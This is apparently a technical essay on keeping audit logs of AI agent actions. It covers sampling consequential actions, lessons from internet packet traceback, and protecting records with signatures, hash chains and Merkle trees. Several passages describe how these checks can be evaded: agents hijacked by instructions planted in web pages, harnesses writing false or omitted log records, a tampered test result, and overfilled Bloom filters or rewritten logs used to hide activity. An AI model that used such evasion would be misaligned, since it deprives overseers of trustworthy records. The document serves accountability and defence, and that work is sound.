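A more useful rule is to choose records by the kind of action the agent took. An action is consequential if it has an effect outside the agent that would be hard to reverse, such as sending a message, moving money, deleting data or granting somebody access. The operator can often recognise such an action from the tool and its arguments, so it can decide to keep the record without waiting for the task to end.

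Keeping the whole task whenever it includes a consequential action can mean keeping most of the log. If 2% of actions are consequential and they fall at random among tasks of 50 actions each, about 64% of tasks ($1-0.98^{50}$) include at least one. In practice such actions probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower that share, but an operator should measure this before committing to the rule.

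### Recording the consequential 2%

The alternative is to record every consequential action individually, plus a small random sample of the rest. On the example platform, consequential actions make up 2% of the billion daily actions, or 20 million. Keeping 0.1% of the other 980 million adds 980,000 records, so the operators together store about 21 million records a day, or 2.1% of the total.

If the rule classifies 90% of harmful actions as consequential, it records all of those and 0.1% of the rest, or 90.01% of all harmful actions. Uniform sampling that records the same number of actions captures only 2.1% of the harmful ones, so choosing by type of action captures about 43 times as many.

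| Approach | Records stored | Chance of having the email | Chance of having all four records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record by record, at random | 2.1% | 2.1% | about 1 in 5 million |
| Whole tasks, at random from the start | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Whole tasks, if they include a consequential action | about 64% | at least 90% | at least 90% |
| Consequential actions, plus 0.1% of the rest | 2.1% | 90% | 0.1% |

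All of these figures are calculated. The 64% figure assumes the 50-action tasks described above, and the last row assumes that the operator samples the remaining records by task.

The capture rate in the last row doesn't reflect a likely gap in the records. The operator will probably have the record of the email but will almost certainly have dropped the record of the planning agent's handover to the mail agent, because that handover is an ordinary internal message. Without it, the investigator can see what the mail agent sent but can't trace it back to the request.

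One remedy is to pass the list of callers down the chain, so that the mail tool's record includes the skill, both agent instances and the employee. These identifiers add perhaps a hundred bytes to a one-kilobyte record. If the email's record survived, the investigator could identify each caller, but not what each component had done. The operator could also hold recent records briefly and save the three earlier ones whenever the mail tool sends something. If every consequential action followed three such records, this would store at most about 8% of all records, plus the small sample.

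The 2% figure is invented but not absurd, since Anthropic's classification found about 0.8% of tool calls on its public API to be irreversible. There is less evidence for the 90%. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) logged every action but used rules to choose which ones a language model would check. This cut token use by 69% and detected 72.8% of unsafe runs, compared with 81.5% when the model checked every action. That experiment measured detection with the full log available. Sigelman and colleagues varied the sampling rate, from every request down to one in 1,024, but measured the effect on speed. Neither experiment shows how often an investigator would find the right instance at a given sampling rate.

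An operator can at least test its own rule by staging harmful actions and counting how many the rule catches. If it catches all 29 of 29, the operator can be about 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of similar actions, since a rule that caught only 90% would pass this test less than 5% of the time ($0.9^{29}$ is 4.7%). The result applies only to the kinds of harm that somebody thought to stage.

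### A harm the rule doesn't recognise

Suppose an agent leaks a customer's data by including it in the address of a web page it opens. The rule treats opening a page as reading, so it does not mark the action as consequential, and the operator records it only if it falls in the 0.1% sample. Uniform sampling would have been about 21 times as likely to record it.

| Approach | Records stored | One leak | 100 leaks in separate tasks |
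|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 2.1% | 2.1% | 88% |
| Consequential actions, plus 0.1% of the rest | 2.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Consequential actions, plus 1% of the rest | 3.0% | 1% | 63% |

The last two columns give the calculated chance of having at least one record of the leak. Raising the random part from 0.1% to 1% increases storage by about 42% and makes the operator ten times as likely to have a record of any single leak. This seems worthwhile, because the random sample is the operator's only protection against harms it didn't anticipate. But no affordable random sample will reliably catch a single act of a new kind.

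Averaged over all harms, the rule is still likely to capture more than uniform sampling that records the same number of actions. If half of all harmful actions were of new kinds that the rule missed completely, and it caught 90% of the others, the operator would capture about 45% overall. Uniform sampling would capture about 2%, so the rule does better if it recognises more than 2% of harmful actions. But its mistakes are systematic. When it misses one leak through a web address, it misses all of them, and they may continue for months because nobody has seen that kind of leak before.

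Some of these misses are avoidable. A rule that looks for a tool named "send email" will miss a new tool named "notify" that also sends email. The operator can treat every unfamiliar tool as consequential until somebody has checked what it can do. This stores more records for a while, but it keeps a new tool's early actions from going mostly unrecorded.

Correcting the rule after an incident can't recover records already dropped, so it would help to keep every record for 30 days and thin the log afterwards. At one kilobyte per record, keeping everything for 30 days and 2.1% of records for the rest of six months would take about 33 terabytes, compared with 183 for keeping everything for six months. With the invented average delay of 45 days before a harm is noticed, 49% of cases would surface while the log was still complete. Keeping everything for only a week would reduce storage to about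 11 terabytes, but only 14% of cases would surface in time. OpenTelemetry also mentions sending unsampled data to cheap storage "just in case".

Random sampling at 0.1% records little from quiet accounts. An account whose agents take 500 routine actions a day leaves one random record every two days on average. Sigelman and colleagues describe Google's move to adaptive sampling, which sets a target number of traces per unit of time for each process, so a larger share is automatically kept from quiet processes. Dividing the platform's 980,000 random records equally among 5,000 accounts would give each account 196 a day. That would cover 39% of the quiet account's routine actions and still 0.1% of an average-sized account's. The rate for the busiest accounts would fall below 0.1%, and an operator could lower its own rate by generating harmless traffic, so the quota should probably come with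 a minimum rate.

### Counting from an uneven sample

Recording consequential actions at a higher rate than other actions makes them overrepresented in the log. They make up only 2% of the platform's activity but would account for about 95% of the stored records. An analyst who ignored the sampling would conclude that the agents mostly send messages and move money.

The correction is to count each record as the number of actions it represents, which is one divided by its probability of being in the sample. This is inverse-probability weighting. Let $y_i$ be whatever the analyst is counting about action $i$ (for example, 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't), and let $\pi_i$ be the probability of keeping its record. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the total, from the set of stored records $R$, is

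$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in R} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Each consequential action has a recording probability of 1 and counts once. Each of the others has a recording probability of 0.001 and counts 1,000 times if recorded. With these weights, the 20 million consequential records and 980,000 others add up to the true total of a billion actions.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be correct on average over many repeated samples. An action with a 0.001 probability of being recorded would appear in about one sample in a thousand and count as 1,000 when it did, so on average it counts once. The estimate misses any action whose probability is zero. An operator that recorded every consequential action and no others could not estimate how often agents leaked data through web addresses.

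Each record has to include its sampling probability, because the operator may change the rule or the rate later. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* defines an "adjusted count", the inverse of the sampling probability, which an analyst can calculate from the stored threshold. A record kept at a 1% rate has an adjusted count of 100. When different services keep records at different rates, many traces are incomplete. *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (Ertl, 2021) gives an unbiased way to estimate totals from these traces too.

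An unbiased estimate can still be far off on a particular day. Suppose the operators learn about the web-address leaks, search one day's records and find five leaks, all from the 0.1% sample. They would estimate that 5,000 leaks happened that day. If they had sampled each record independently, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1,600 to 11,700. Uniform sampling at 2.1% would have produced about 105 records from 5,000 leaks, and the standard error would have been about 10% of the estimate.

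Even a large increase in an estimate from sampled logs may not be statistically significant. *Uncertainty in Aggregate Metrics from Sampled Distributed Traces* (Coehlo, Merchant and Stokely, 2012) used weighted samples from Dapper, Google's tracing system, to estimate how often Google's systems accessed two sets of stored data. In one day, the estimate rose about 65-fold for one set and about 300-fold for the other. Only the 65-fold increase was statistically significant, and only that increase persisted after the first spike.

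They also show that the uncertainty depends on the probability of keeping two records together. Trace-consistent sampling is therefore worse for counting than sampling records independently. If the 5,000 leaks came from 100 tasks with 50 leaks each, a 0.1% sample of whole tasks would miss all of them on about 90% of days. On the other days, the estimate would be at least 50,000. The operator might therefore sample routine records independently to count leaks, and use the list of callers in the consequential records to preserve the chains.

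Weighting doesn't help with attribution, though. Of the estimated 5,000 leaks, the operators would know which instance was responsible for only five.

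## What internet traceback teaches about partial records

Around 2000, internet engineers faced a similar shortage of evidence. Attackers were flooding websites with so much traffic that the sites stopped working, and even a million packets gave a victim no reliable information about their origin. Every packet carries a source address, but the sending machine fills in that field and can enter any address. Routers, which pass packets from one link to the next, mostly use the destination address and keep no record of what they have forwarded.

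Network staff sometimes traced a flood of packets by hand. They found which link the packets were arriving on, called the company at the other end and asked it to do the same. This worked only while the attack was running and only if every company on the route helped. Researchers looked for a method that would work after the attack ended, using whatever traces remained.

### Marking packets at random

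*Practical Network Support for IP Traceback* (Savage, Wetherall and colleagues, 2000) proposed that routers write their addresses into the packets they forward. A packet has little spare room, so each router marks a packet with probability $p$, overwriting any earlier mark, and otherwise leaves the existing mark in place. The victim of an attack collects marks from many packets until it can reconstruct the complete path.

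In the version called edge sampling, a mark names a link between two routers and how far that link is from the victim. It has three fields: start, end and distance. A router that decides to mark a packet writes its address under "start" and sets the distance to 0. A router that doesn't mark the packet adds 1 to the distance, and if the distance was 0, it also writes its own address under "end". Here is one packet crossing four routers, of which only B decides to mark it:

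| Router | Start | End | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | whatever the sender wrote | whatever the sender wrote | sender's number plus 1 |
| B | B | whatever the sender wrote | 0 |
| C | B | C | 1 |
| D | B | C | 2 |

The victim learns that the packet crossed the link from B to C. The last link, from D to the victim, has distance 0, so the link from B to C, with distance 2, is third from the end.

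The victim has to wait longest for a mark from the farthest router. If that router is $d$ hops away, its mark arrives only if it marks the packet and the $d-1$ routers after it don't, which has probability $p(1-p)^{d-1}$. The victim needs a mark from every router, much like someone collecting a full set of cards who gets one at random in each box. With $d$ equally common cards, this takes about $d \ln d$ draws. Savage and colleagues treat every router's mark as being as rare as the farthest one's, so a packet brings some mark with probability at least $d\,p(1-p)^{d-1}$. Dividing the first figure by the second gives their bound on the expected number of packets, $X$:

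$$E(X) < \frac{\ln d}{p(1-p)^{d-1}}$$

They chose $p = 0.04$ because few internet paths were longer than 25 hops, and Brust and Kiremire (2016), in *A Concise Network-Centric Survey of IP Traceback Schemes*, list several later schemes that kept this value. It gives these results (calculated):

| | 10 hops | 25 hops |
|---|---|---|
| Packets with the farthest router's mark | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Expected packets, by the formula | about 83 | about 214 |
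| Packets that no router marked | 66% | 36% |

The formula gives slightly low values for short paths. The exact result for the card problem uses the harmonic number $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/d$. *Algorithms for Reconstructing DDoS Attack Graphs Using Probabilistic Packet Marking* (Barak-Pelleg, Berend and colleagues, 2023) uses this number in place of $\ln d$. With this change, the bounds are 106 and 254 packets, and the true average for 10 hops is at least 87 (calculated).

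The practical version needs many more packets. Recording a link takes 72 bits, but Savage and colleagues could reuse only 16, in a header field that fewer than 0.25% of packets needed. They compressed each link, added a check code and split the result into eight fragments, so the victim of an attack 10 hops away needs just under 1,300 packets on average to reconstruct the path. In their simulations, most paths took between 1,000 and 2,000 packets, which a flood can deliver in a few seconds.

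The victim doesn't know the length of the path in advance, so an unbroken path might stop short of the attacker. One of Barak-Pelleg and colleagues' algorithms keeps collecting packets until a further link, if there were one, would almost certainly have appeared. With nine links found and $p = 0.04$, a tenth would have less than a 5% chance of not appearing in 107 packets (calculated). An investigator with an unbroken delegation chain likewise can't be sure that the last caller found was the first to act, but may have only one email as evidence.

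### One email, one mark

Suppose the four components behind the email with the customer's file had marked messages this way, using the best setting, $p = 0.25$. About 32% of emails would arrive with no mark, and 11% would carry the planning agent's mark. The customer would need about 14 emails from the same chain, on average, to collect all four marks (calculated), but has only one.

Changing $p$ doesn't help, because a new mark replaces the old one and a single email can carry at most one. That mark identifies a link, and so at most two of the four components. Savage and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers send many packets. Their method has the same weakness as random sampling of log records, which also rarely captures a single act.

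Better encoding reduces the number of packets the victim needs, but not always to one. Das, Agarwal and Vishwanath (2009), in *On Algebraic Traceback in Dynamic Networks*, review a scheme in which every router adds its identity to a running calculation inside the packet. Each marked packet gives the victim one equation, and solving for a path of $d$ unknown routers takes $d$ equations. A path of ten routers therefore requires ten marked packets, even if the first router starts every mark and no marks are forged.

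### False marks

A packet that no router marks reaches the victim with whatever the sender put in the marking fields. With a marking probability of $p = 0.04$ and a path of 10 hops, 66% of packets arrive unmarked. In *On the Effectiveness of Probabilistic Packet Marking for IP Traceback*, Park and Lee (2001) worked out how much confusion an attacker can cause by forging those fields.

The distance field limits where an attacker can insert false links. Every router that leaves a packet unmarked adds 1 to the field, so a false mark that crosses ten routers arrives with a distance of at least 10. The attacker therefore can't insert a false link between itself and the victim, but it can add false links beyond the true path and make the traffic appear to come from farther away.

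In Park and Lee's model, the first router's mark names the link to the true sender. An attacker hides this link by inventing others that appear equally often. The true link is in $p(1-p)^{d-1}$ of the packets, and the attacker controls the marks in $(1-p)^d$ of them. Dividing the second by the first gives the number of false links that it can make as common as the true one:

$$m = \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{1}{p} - 1$$

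At $p = 0.04$ this is 24, so the victim would have 25 equally likely senders, of which 24 are innocent (calculated).

A higher marking probability leaves less room for false marks. At $p = 0.5$ the attacker can forge only one link that looks as likely as the true one. But the farthest router's mark then survives in only one packet in 1,024, and the formula gives about 2,358 packets for a 10-hop path instead of 83. Park and Lee looked for the best compromise and found that, for a single attacker who sends thousands of packets, the victim could narrow the source to between two and five equally likely sites. With much less traffic, and so fewer marks, the number could approach 20.

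For an agent platform, a false mark is worse than a missing one, because it can point to an operator who had nothing to do with the email. Savage and colleagues suggested that each router include a secret code in its marks, which the victim could later check with the router's owner. Signed records, which the next section covers, allow the same check without contacting the owner.

### Storing a digest of every packet

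In *Hash-Based IP Traceback* (2001), Snoeren, Partridge and colleagues objected that one well-aimed packet could disable some computers of the time, so a victim might have only one packet to trace. In their system, SPIE, each router stores digests of all the packets it forwards.

A victim supplies the packet, its approximate arrival time and the last router it passed through. The system checks that router's stored digests for a match, then those of its neighbours. When a neighbour has a match, the system checks that router's neighbours, and it continues until no further router matches. The packet carries no mark that the sender could forge.

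A full copy of the traffic would have taken far too much space. Snoeren and colleagues estimate that a router with 16 fast links would need 1.2 terabytes to store one minute of packets. Their digests need storage equal to about 0.5% of link capacity, or roughly five bits per 1,000-bit packet. Even with digests, a large core router would need 23.4 gigabytes per minute.

They assumed that a victim would identify the packet and start the search within about a minute, before the router discarded its digests to make room for new ones. That is reasonable for a flood, which the victim notices immediately, but the customer took two days to hear about the missing file. Agents act so much less often than routers forward packets that an operator can keep digests for months.

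### A Bloom filter for each instance

SPIE can use as few as five bits per packet because it records packets in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that can show whether a particular item was added but can't list its contents.

A toy filter for emails might have 20 bits, all initially 0, and three hash functions, each of which turns an email into a number from 1 to 20. If the first email gives 3, 8 and 14, the software sets those three bits to 1. If the second gives 5, 8 and 19, the software sets bits 5 and 19 to 1 and leaves bit 8, which is already 1. To look for an email later, an investigator computes its three numbers and checks those bits. An email that gives 3, 11 and 19 can't be in the filter, because bit 11 is still 0. An email that gives 3, 5 and 19 seems to be there even though nobody added it, because the first two emails set all three of its bits.

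A Bloom filter therefore never misses an item that somebody added, but it sometimes reports one that nobody did. For a filter of $m$ bits that holds $n$ items and uses $k$ hash functions, Snoeren and colleagues give the chance of a false match as

$$P \approx \left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

The part in brackets is roughly the share of bits set to 1. A false match happens when all $k$ of an item's bits are among them.

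On the example platform, each of the 100,000 instances could have its own filter for each day's 10,000 actions. When the customer complains, an investigator would test the email against all 100,000 filters. The results depend on the size of the filters (all calculated):

| Bits per action | Hash functions | Storage per day, whole platform | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.63 GB | about 9,200 |
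| 10 | 7 | 1.25 GB | about 820 |
| 20 | 14 | 2.5 GB | about 7 |
| 30 | 21 | 3.75 GB | about 0.06 |

At 10 bits per action, a search returns about 821 suspects, including the true sender. If the filters used 30 bits per action instead, about 95% of searches would return only the true sender. Six months of the 30-bit filters would take up about 686 gigabytes, compared with 183 terabytes for one-kilobyte records of the same actions.

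The figures assume that the investigator knows the date. Searching 45 days of filters would multiply the false matches by 45, to about 2.5 at 30 bits per action. The figures also assume that no instance exceeds the 10,000 actions its filter was built for. An instance that took 50,000 actions in a day would set so many bits that its filter would match about 53% of emails it had never sent. An operator could overfill its filters to hide. SPIE replaces each table before it gets too full, and an agent platform could start a new filter after every 10,000 actions.

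A Bloom filter may be the wrong choice for agents. Routers needed one because they had to record millions of packets a second in scarce, fast memory. A platform could instead write a plain list of 64-bit digests for each instance. These lists would take 8 gigabytes a day, and a search of one day's lists would have about a one in 18 billion chance of a false match (calculated). Each entry could also include a time or point to a fuller record, which a filter can't do. A filter would save about four gigabytes a day, but that doesn't seem worth losing this information.

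Snoeren and colleagues argue that digests protect privacy, because someone who breaks into a router finds no packet contents. Digests protect agents' actions less well, because many actions are easy to guess. Anyone who has an instance's digests and knows how they were made can test whether the instance approved a particular payment by hashing every plausible amount and looking for a match. The platform can prevent this by including a secret key in the hash and letting only the investigator use the key.

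### Rewriting and retries

A digest search works only if the item that arrived matches the one the sender recorded. Routers change parts of every packet, including the counter that limits its hops. SPIE leaves those parts out and computes its digests from 28 bytes that normally stay the same. In a sample of almost a million different packets from a wide-area link, only about 0.0009% shared those 28 bytes with another packet. The rate was 0.139% on a local network, where traffic was less varied.

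Some changes also affect the 28 bytes, such as when a router splits a packet or replaces its source address. SPIE's routers then store enough information to reconstruct the original packet so that the search can continue. The extra storage is manageable because such changes are rare. Snoeren and colleagues cite a study in which common changes of this kind affected less than 3% of traffic, though that study left out address translation.

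Emails are less stable because a mail gateway may add a legal notice, replace web links with safer ones or encode an attachment differently. Any of these changes would alter a digest of the whole message, so the operator should compute separate digests of the parts most likely to stay the same, such as the decoded attachment and the recipient's address. The gateway can also record digests from before and after its changes together.

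If many instances sent the same price list, the attachment's digest would correctly match all of them and so couldn't distinguish between them. Adding the recipient's address would separate most of them.

If an agent tries to send the same email four times, all four attempts have the same digest. A Bloom filter is the same after the fourth attempt as after the first, so it can't show how often the agent tried. Including the time of each attempt in its digest makes the four distinct, but then the customer can't reproduce the right digest without knowing the exact time the operator used. It is better to store the time separately from the digest, which a plain list allows. If another instance takes over a failed task and repeats the email, both instances' records will match, and the investigator needs the results of the two calls to tell which email arrived.

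The larger difficulty is that an agent's work changes form at every step of the chain, whereas a packet is still recognisable after ten routers. The employee asks for the month's invoices, the planning agent writes instructions for the mail agent, and the mail tool sends a file. These messages share no text that a digest could match. Searching for the email would find the instance that called the mail tool but not the planning agent that instructed it. To trace the earlier steps, the investigator needs an identifier that travels with the task, or a list of callers.

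### What carries over to agents

Every agent message can carry its whole signed chain of callers, so agents don't need the random marks that Savage and colleagues adopted because packets were short of space. They considered a simpler method, in which every router adds its address to the packet, so that one packet would reveal the whole path. They rejected it because it was too much work for routers and packets might not have enough room. A chain of five callers, each with a 16-byte identifier and a 64-byte signature, would take up 400 bytes. That would roughly quadruple the size of the average internet packet of the time, but it is 0.4% of a 100-kilobyte model input (calculated).

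False source addresses are also less of a threat. *Patterns and Interactions in Network Security* (Zave and Rexford, 2020) explains that an attacker who fakes its address never receives the reply it needs to open a two-way connection. Most of what agents do, such as calling an online service or handing an email to a mail server, needs such a connection. The customer's mail server therefore probably has the true network address of the machine that delivered the email, although that machine may belong to a mail service with thousands of users. The sender's email address is still easy to fake.

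One rule about trust does carry over. Snoeren and colleagues point out that a trace is reliable only from the victim back to the first router an attacker controls, because that router can invent the earlier history. They assumed that attackers would seldom control routers, but on an agent platform the operator runs the harness, so a dishonest operator controls most of the chain from the start. The customer can rely on the receiving mail server and perhaps on the platform's gateway, which may be enough to identify the account. The customer then has only the operator's word for which employee or instance was behind the email.

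Traceback also stops at the machine that sent the traffic. Attackers commonly sent floods through computers they had broken into, which Savage and colleagues called "laundering". They suggested, without developing the idea, that such a server could copy the marks from each request into its reply so the trace could continue past it. Similarly, if instructions on a web page made a hijacked agent send the file, the chain of callers leads to an innocent employee. The agent's harness could record in the chain the addresses of the pages the agent had read, which would at least give the investigator somewhere to look next.

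A chain that travels with an email also reveals details to the recipient, such as which employee made a request and how the operator organises its agents. The operator could attach a random reference number instead and keep the chain in its own log. The customer would then again depend on the operator to look up the number and to keep its records long enough.

Getting everyone to take part in tracing was difficult on the internet and probably will be for agents. SPIE can follow a packet only through networks that use it, and *On the (in)effectiveness of Probabilistic Marking for IP Traceback under DDoS Attacks* criticises it for needing complete or very dense deployment. Snoeren and colleagues expected many internet providers to run separate systems, each of which would have to authorise its neighbours' searches. Edge sampling copes better with gaps, since a mark can link two participating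 routers even if non-participating routers lie between them. A signed chain can also survive an outside vendor's skill that adds nothing to it, as long as the skill passes the chain on.

A good technical solution may still go unused. Park and Lee remark that false source addresses would disappear if every internet provider blocked them, which was technically easy. Many providers didn't, partly because of the administrative work, and a provider that did mainly protected other people's customers. An agent platform has more control over its users than the internet's designers had, and its mail gateway could refuse any email without a valid chain. The platform would also have to block direct connections to outside mail servers, since agents could use them to bypass the gateway.

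## Protecting records against forgery and loss

A log with the right fields is enough to find instance 48213 if the operator is honest and nobody has broken into its systems. Otherwise, the investigator also needs a way to tell whether the log is true. A record can be false in several ways, and no single defence covers all of them.

| What is false | Example | Defence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
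| Author | The record names instance 48190, which didn't send the email | A separate signing key for each instance | Somebody else uses instance 48213's key |
| Content | An employee changes the recipient's address after the complaint | A hash chain whose latest hash an outsider holds | The address was wrong from the start |
| Order | An approval given after the email appears before it | Sequence numbers inside the chain | The harness wrote the events down in the wrong order |
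| Absence | The log has no record of the email | Sequence numbers if somebody deleted it, a second party's log if nobody wrote it | Neither party recorded the email |
| Input | The mail tool reports a saved draft but sends the email | A record made where the email leaves | That record is false too |

### Signatures, and who holds the key

A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from a record. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the record, but can't use that key to sign. If each of the 100,000 instances has its own private key, and the operators keep a register of the public keys, instance 48190 can't sign as instance 48213 unless somebody shares or steals 48213's private key.

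Many agents can run commands and read files, so instructions in a malicious web page could get an agent to reveal a key stored on its machine. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system in which the software running the agent holds no keys. A service on another machine checks who is calling, decides whether to allow each tool call, and writes the log. A hijacked agent could still ask the service to send a harmful email, but it couldn't copy the key and sign records elsewhere.

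This protects the operator from its agents, but it doesn't protect the customer from an operator that runs the signing service, because that operator can sign any record with any of its instances' keys. From a valid signature by instance 48213, the customer can conclude only that somebody with access to its key signed the record.

A stolen key also casts doubt on older records, because the thief could write new ones and backdate them. *NovaFabric* (2026) credits Schneier and Kelsey with a defence called forward security. After each entry, the logging software runs its secret key through a one-way function, keeps the result as the next key and deletes the old one. A thief who gets the current key can't compute the earlier keys from it, and so can't forge earlier entries. An operator that kept a copy of the first key could compute all the later ones, so the method doesn't prevent forgery by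 the operator.

### A hash chain with four records

A hash chain ties each record to the one before it by hashing the new record together with the previous hash and storing the result. Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte output. In a toy version where each record is a number, the software multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the record, and stores the remainder after dividing by 97.

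| No. | Action | Record | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the invoice list | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Open the customer's file | 45 | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129 | 32 |
| 3 | Send the email | 30 | 7 × 32 + 30 = 254 | 60 |
| 4 | Mark the task as done | 8 | 7 × 60 + 8 = 428 | 40 |

Suppose somebody later changes record 3 to 51, the number for a saved draft, and recomputes the chain. The last hash becomes 90 instead of 40. Deleting record 3 gives 38, and swapping records 2 and 3 gives 89. Anyone who noted the 40 at the time can tell that the log has changed. (A forger could easily find other records that also lead to 40, but nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256.)

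Each row in the *aiAuthZ* log has a sequence number as well as its own hash and the previous row's hash, so a check can distinguish a missing row from an altered one. But somebody with full control of the database can renumber the rows and recompute every hash. According to *aiAuthZ*, only an external anchor, a copy of the latest hash kept out of that person's reach, would reveal such a rewrite.

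*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders still have to trust the operator when an append-only log is kept in the operator's own systems. To reduce that reliance, the operator could regularly send a hash of the log to a timestamping service, the platform or a public log. Sending a 32-byte hash every minute would take only 46 kilobytes a day (calculated). The operator could then no longer secretly change the record of an email sent at 14:32 once the 14:33 hash had been sent.

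Nian and colleagues point out that signing a log later can't show that nobody changed it earlier. If the operator first signs its log when the customer complains, two days after the email, the signature can't rule out changes made during those two days.

### Proving one record among a billion

Checking one record against an anchored chain means recomputing every later link, which could be hundreds of millions of them on the example platform. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single root hash remains. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, gives the rule for each point $i$ in the tree, where the bar means joining the two hashes together:

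$$h_i = h(h_{left(i)} \mid h_{right(i)})$$

With the same toy function, records 1 and 2 (12 and 45) combine to give 32, records 3 and 4 (30 and 8) give 24, and these give a root of 54. To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the operator supplies record 4 and the result 32. A checker who has record 3 computes 7 × 30 + 8, which leaves 24, then 7 × 32 + 24, which leaves 54, and compares 54 with the anchored root. In a real tree, the operator would supply the hash of record 4 instead of the record itself.

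Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since $2^{30}$ is just over a billion, a proof for one of the platform's billion daily records takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes (calculated).

*PDFS* (2018) describes a tree by Crosby and Wallach for logs whose keeper doesn't have to be trusted. The keeper can prove that an entry is still in the log and that a later version of the log extends an earlier one. If four more records join the toy tree, the new root combines the old root, 54, with the root of the new four. The operator supplies the root of the new four, and anyone who kept the 54 can check that the first four records haven't changed. A dishonest operator could still give different roots to different people, so those people need to compare the roots they received.

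### When the harness writes a false record

Chains, trees and anchors protect a record only after the harness has written it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent's harness, and then made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

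Zhao and colleagues extend their proof about omitted emails to signed and hash-chained logs, even those with outside checkpoints, so adding such checkpoints wouldn't have helped. They cite a draft internet standard for agent identity that requires tamper-evident audit records. The requirement is useful, but an operator could meet it with a log that leaves out the email.

Dai and colleagues exposed all 28 false records by comparing the harness's log with a second log, written by a process outside the harness. The second log recorded everything that passed between harness and model, every program started, and every file changed. The harness had omitted any entry that appeared only in the outside log, and had invented or changed any entry that appeared only in its own.

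In a stricter test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before running agents on another company's model. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. Reading a record by itself works much less well. In a test on other runs, the best-performing language model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of genuine ones. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% and 10%.

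The outside log also revealed gaps that nobody had planted. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejected a reply from the model, for example because it contained several tool calls at once, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

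These experiments used five coding harnesses on tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may differ for agents that run for days. They also assumed that the harness couldn't bypass the outside log, which Dai and colleagues enforced by making the logging process the only way out of each run's network. A dishonest operator controls the network as well as the harness, and could give an agent a second way out or rewrite the outside log. The model provider's records are a check on rewriting, because the operator can't edit them. In the stricter test, all 708 model calls matched the provider's stored copies exactly.

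### True records of false inputs

A record can be accurate, signed and anchored and still mislead if the harness received false data. Dai and colleagues inserted a program that changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's log. The outside log of model traffic contained the same false result. But the log of programs also recorded the test's exit code, a number showing whether the program succeeded. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and raised no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

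An exit code might show that the mail program finished without an error, but it wouldn't show who received the email with the customer's file. The investigator needs the mail gateway's log to find that out.

Approvals need the same kind of outside check. Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which an agent's chat window logs an employee's confirmation for an email, but the authorisation server, which another team runs, has no approval for it. For another email, the server's log shows that a person approved a specific recipient and attachment hash. The hash in the agent's log matches, and so does the one the gateway computed on delivery. An investigator can therefore rule out that the agent sent a different file from the one the person approved.

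When an instruction planted in a web page hijacks an agent, even complete and accurate logs show only that the agent read the page and followed the instruction. They can't show that the employee wanted the file sent.

### Committing before sampling

Suppose an operator keeps 2.1% of its records under the rule discussed earlier and builds its hash chain from those. The chain links each surviving record to the next and passes every check. If the record of the email is missing, the operator can claim that the sampling rule dropped it, and the chain would be identical if the operator had deleted it on purpose. Numbering the records before sampling would show how many are missing, but not whether the operator followed its own rule in choosing which ones to drop.

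The remedy is to commit to every record first and choose which to keep afterwards:

1. The harness divides each record into the instance number, the content that went out (here, the attachment) and all the other fields. It hashes the content and the other fields separately, each with a secret random number called a salt, which prevents outsiders from testing guesses.
2. It hashes the instance number and the two salted hashes together, and the result becomes a leaf of the day's Merkle tree. Every minute, the operator sends the latest root to an outside party.
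3. Only then does the operator apply the sampling rule.
4. The operator stores the selected records in full. For the rest it deletes the text but keeps the instance number and the two hashes.

With eight bytes for the instance number and 32 for each hash, this takes 72 bytes per record, or 72 gigabytes a day for the whole platform. Over six months that comes to about 13 terabytes, plus 4 for the 2.1% of records kept in full, compared with 183 terabytes for keeping everything. The operator can derive the salts from one secret key and each record's number, so it doesn't need to store a billion of them. (All of this is arithmetic.)

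Computing power shouldn't be an obstacle either. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports a Merkle-tree system that handles more than 130,000 records a second, while the example platform averages about 11,600.

### Letting a public random number choose

An operator that picks its own random sample after committing to its records can still favour harmless ones. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a system that picks the sample using a random number from a network of independent organisations, which publishes a new number every three seconds. The system is designed for private collections such as AI test questions, but it could also be used for logs.

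The owner of the data registers its commitment with several independent servers. The random number published two rounds after the owner signs the commitment, three to six seconds later, determines which items the owner must reveal. Servers reject late commitments, and an owner that can't produce a selected item fails the audit. Committing to 100,000 items took 200 milliseconds and 67 bytes per item.

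Sampling agent logs with a random number revealed only after the records are fixed would remove the need for a secret sampling key, since nobody could know the sample beforehand. The operator could still keep the record of every consequential action and use the random number only to sample the rest.

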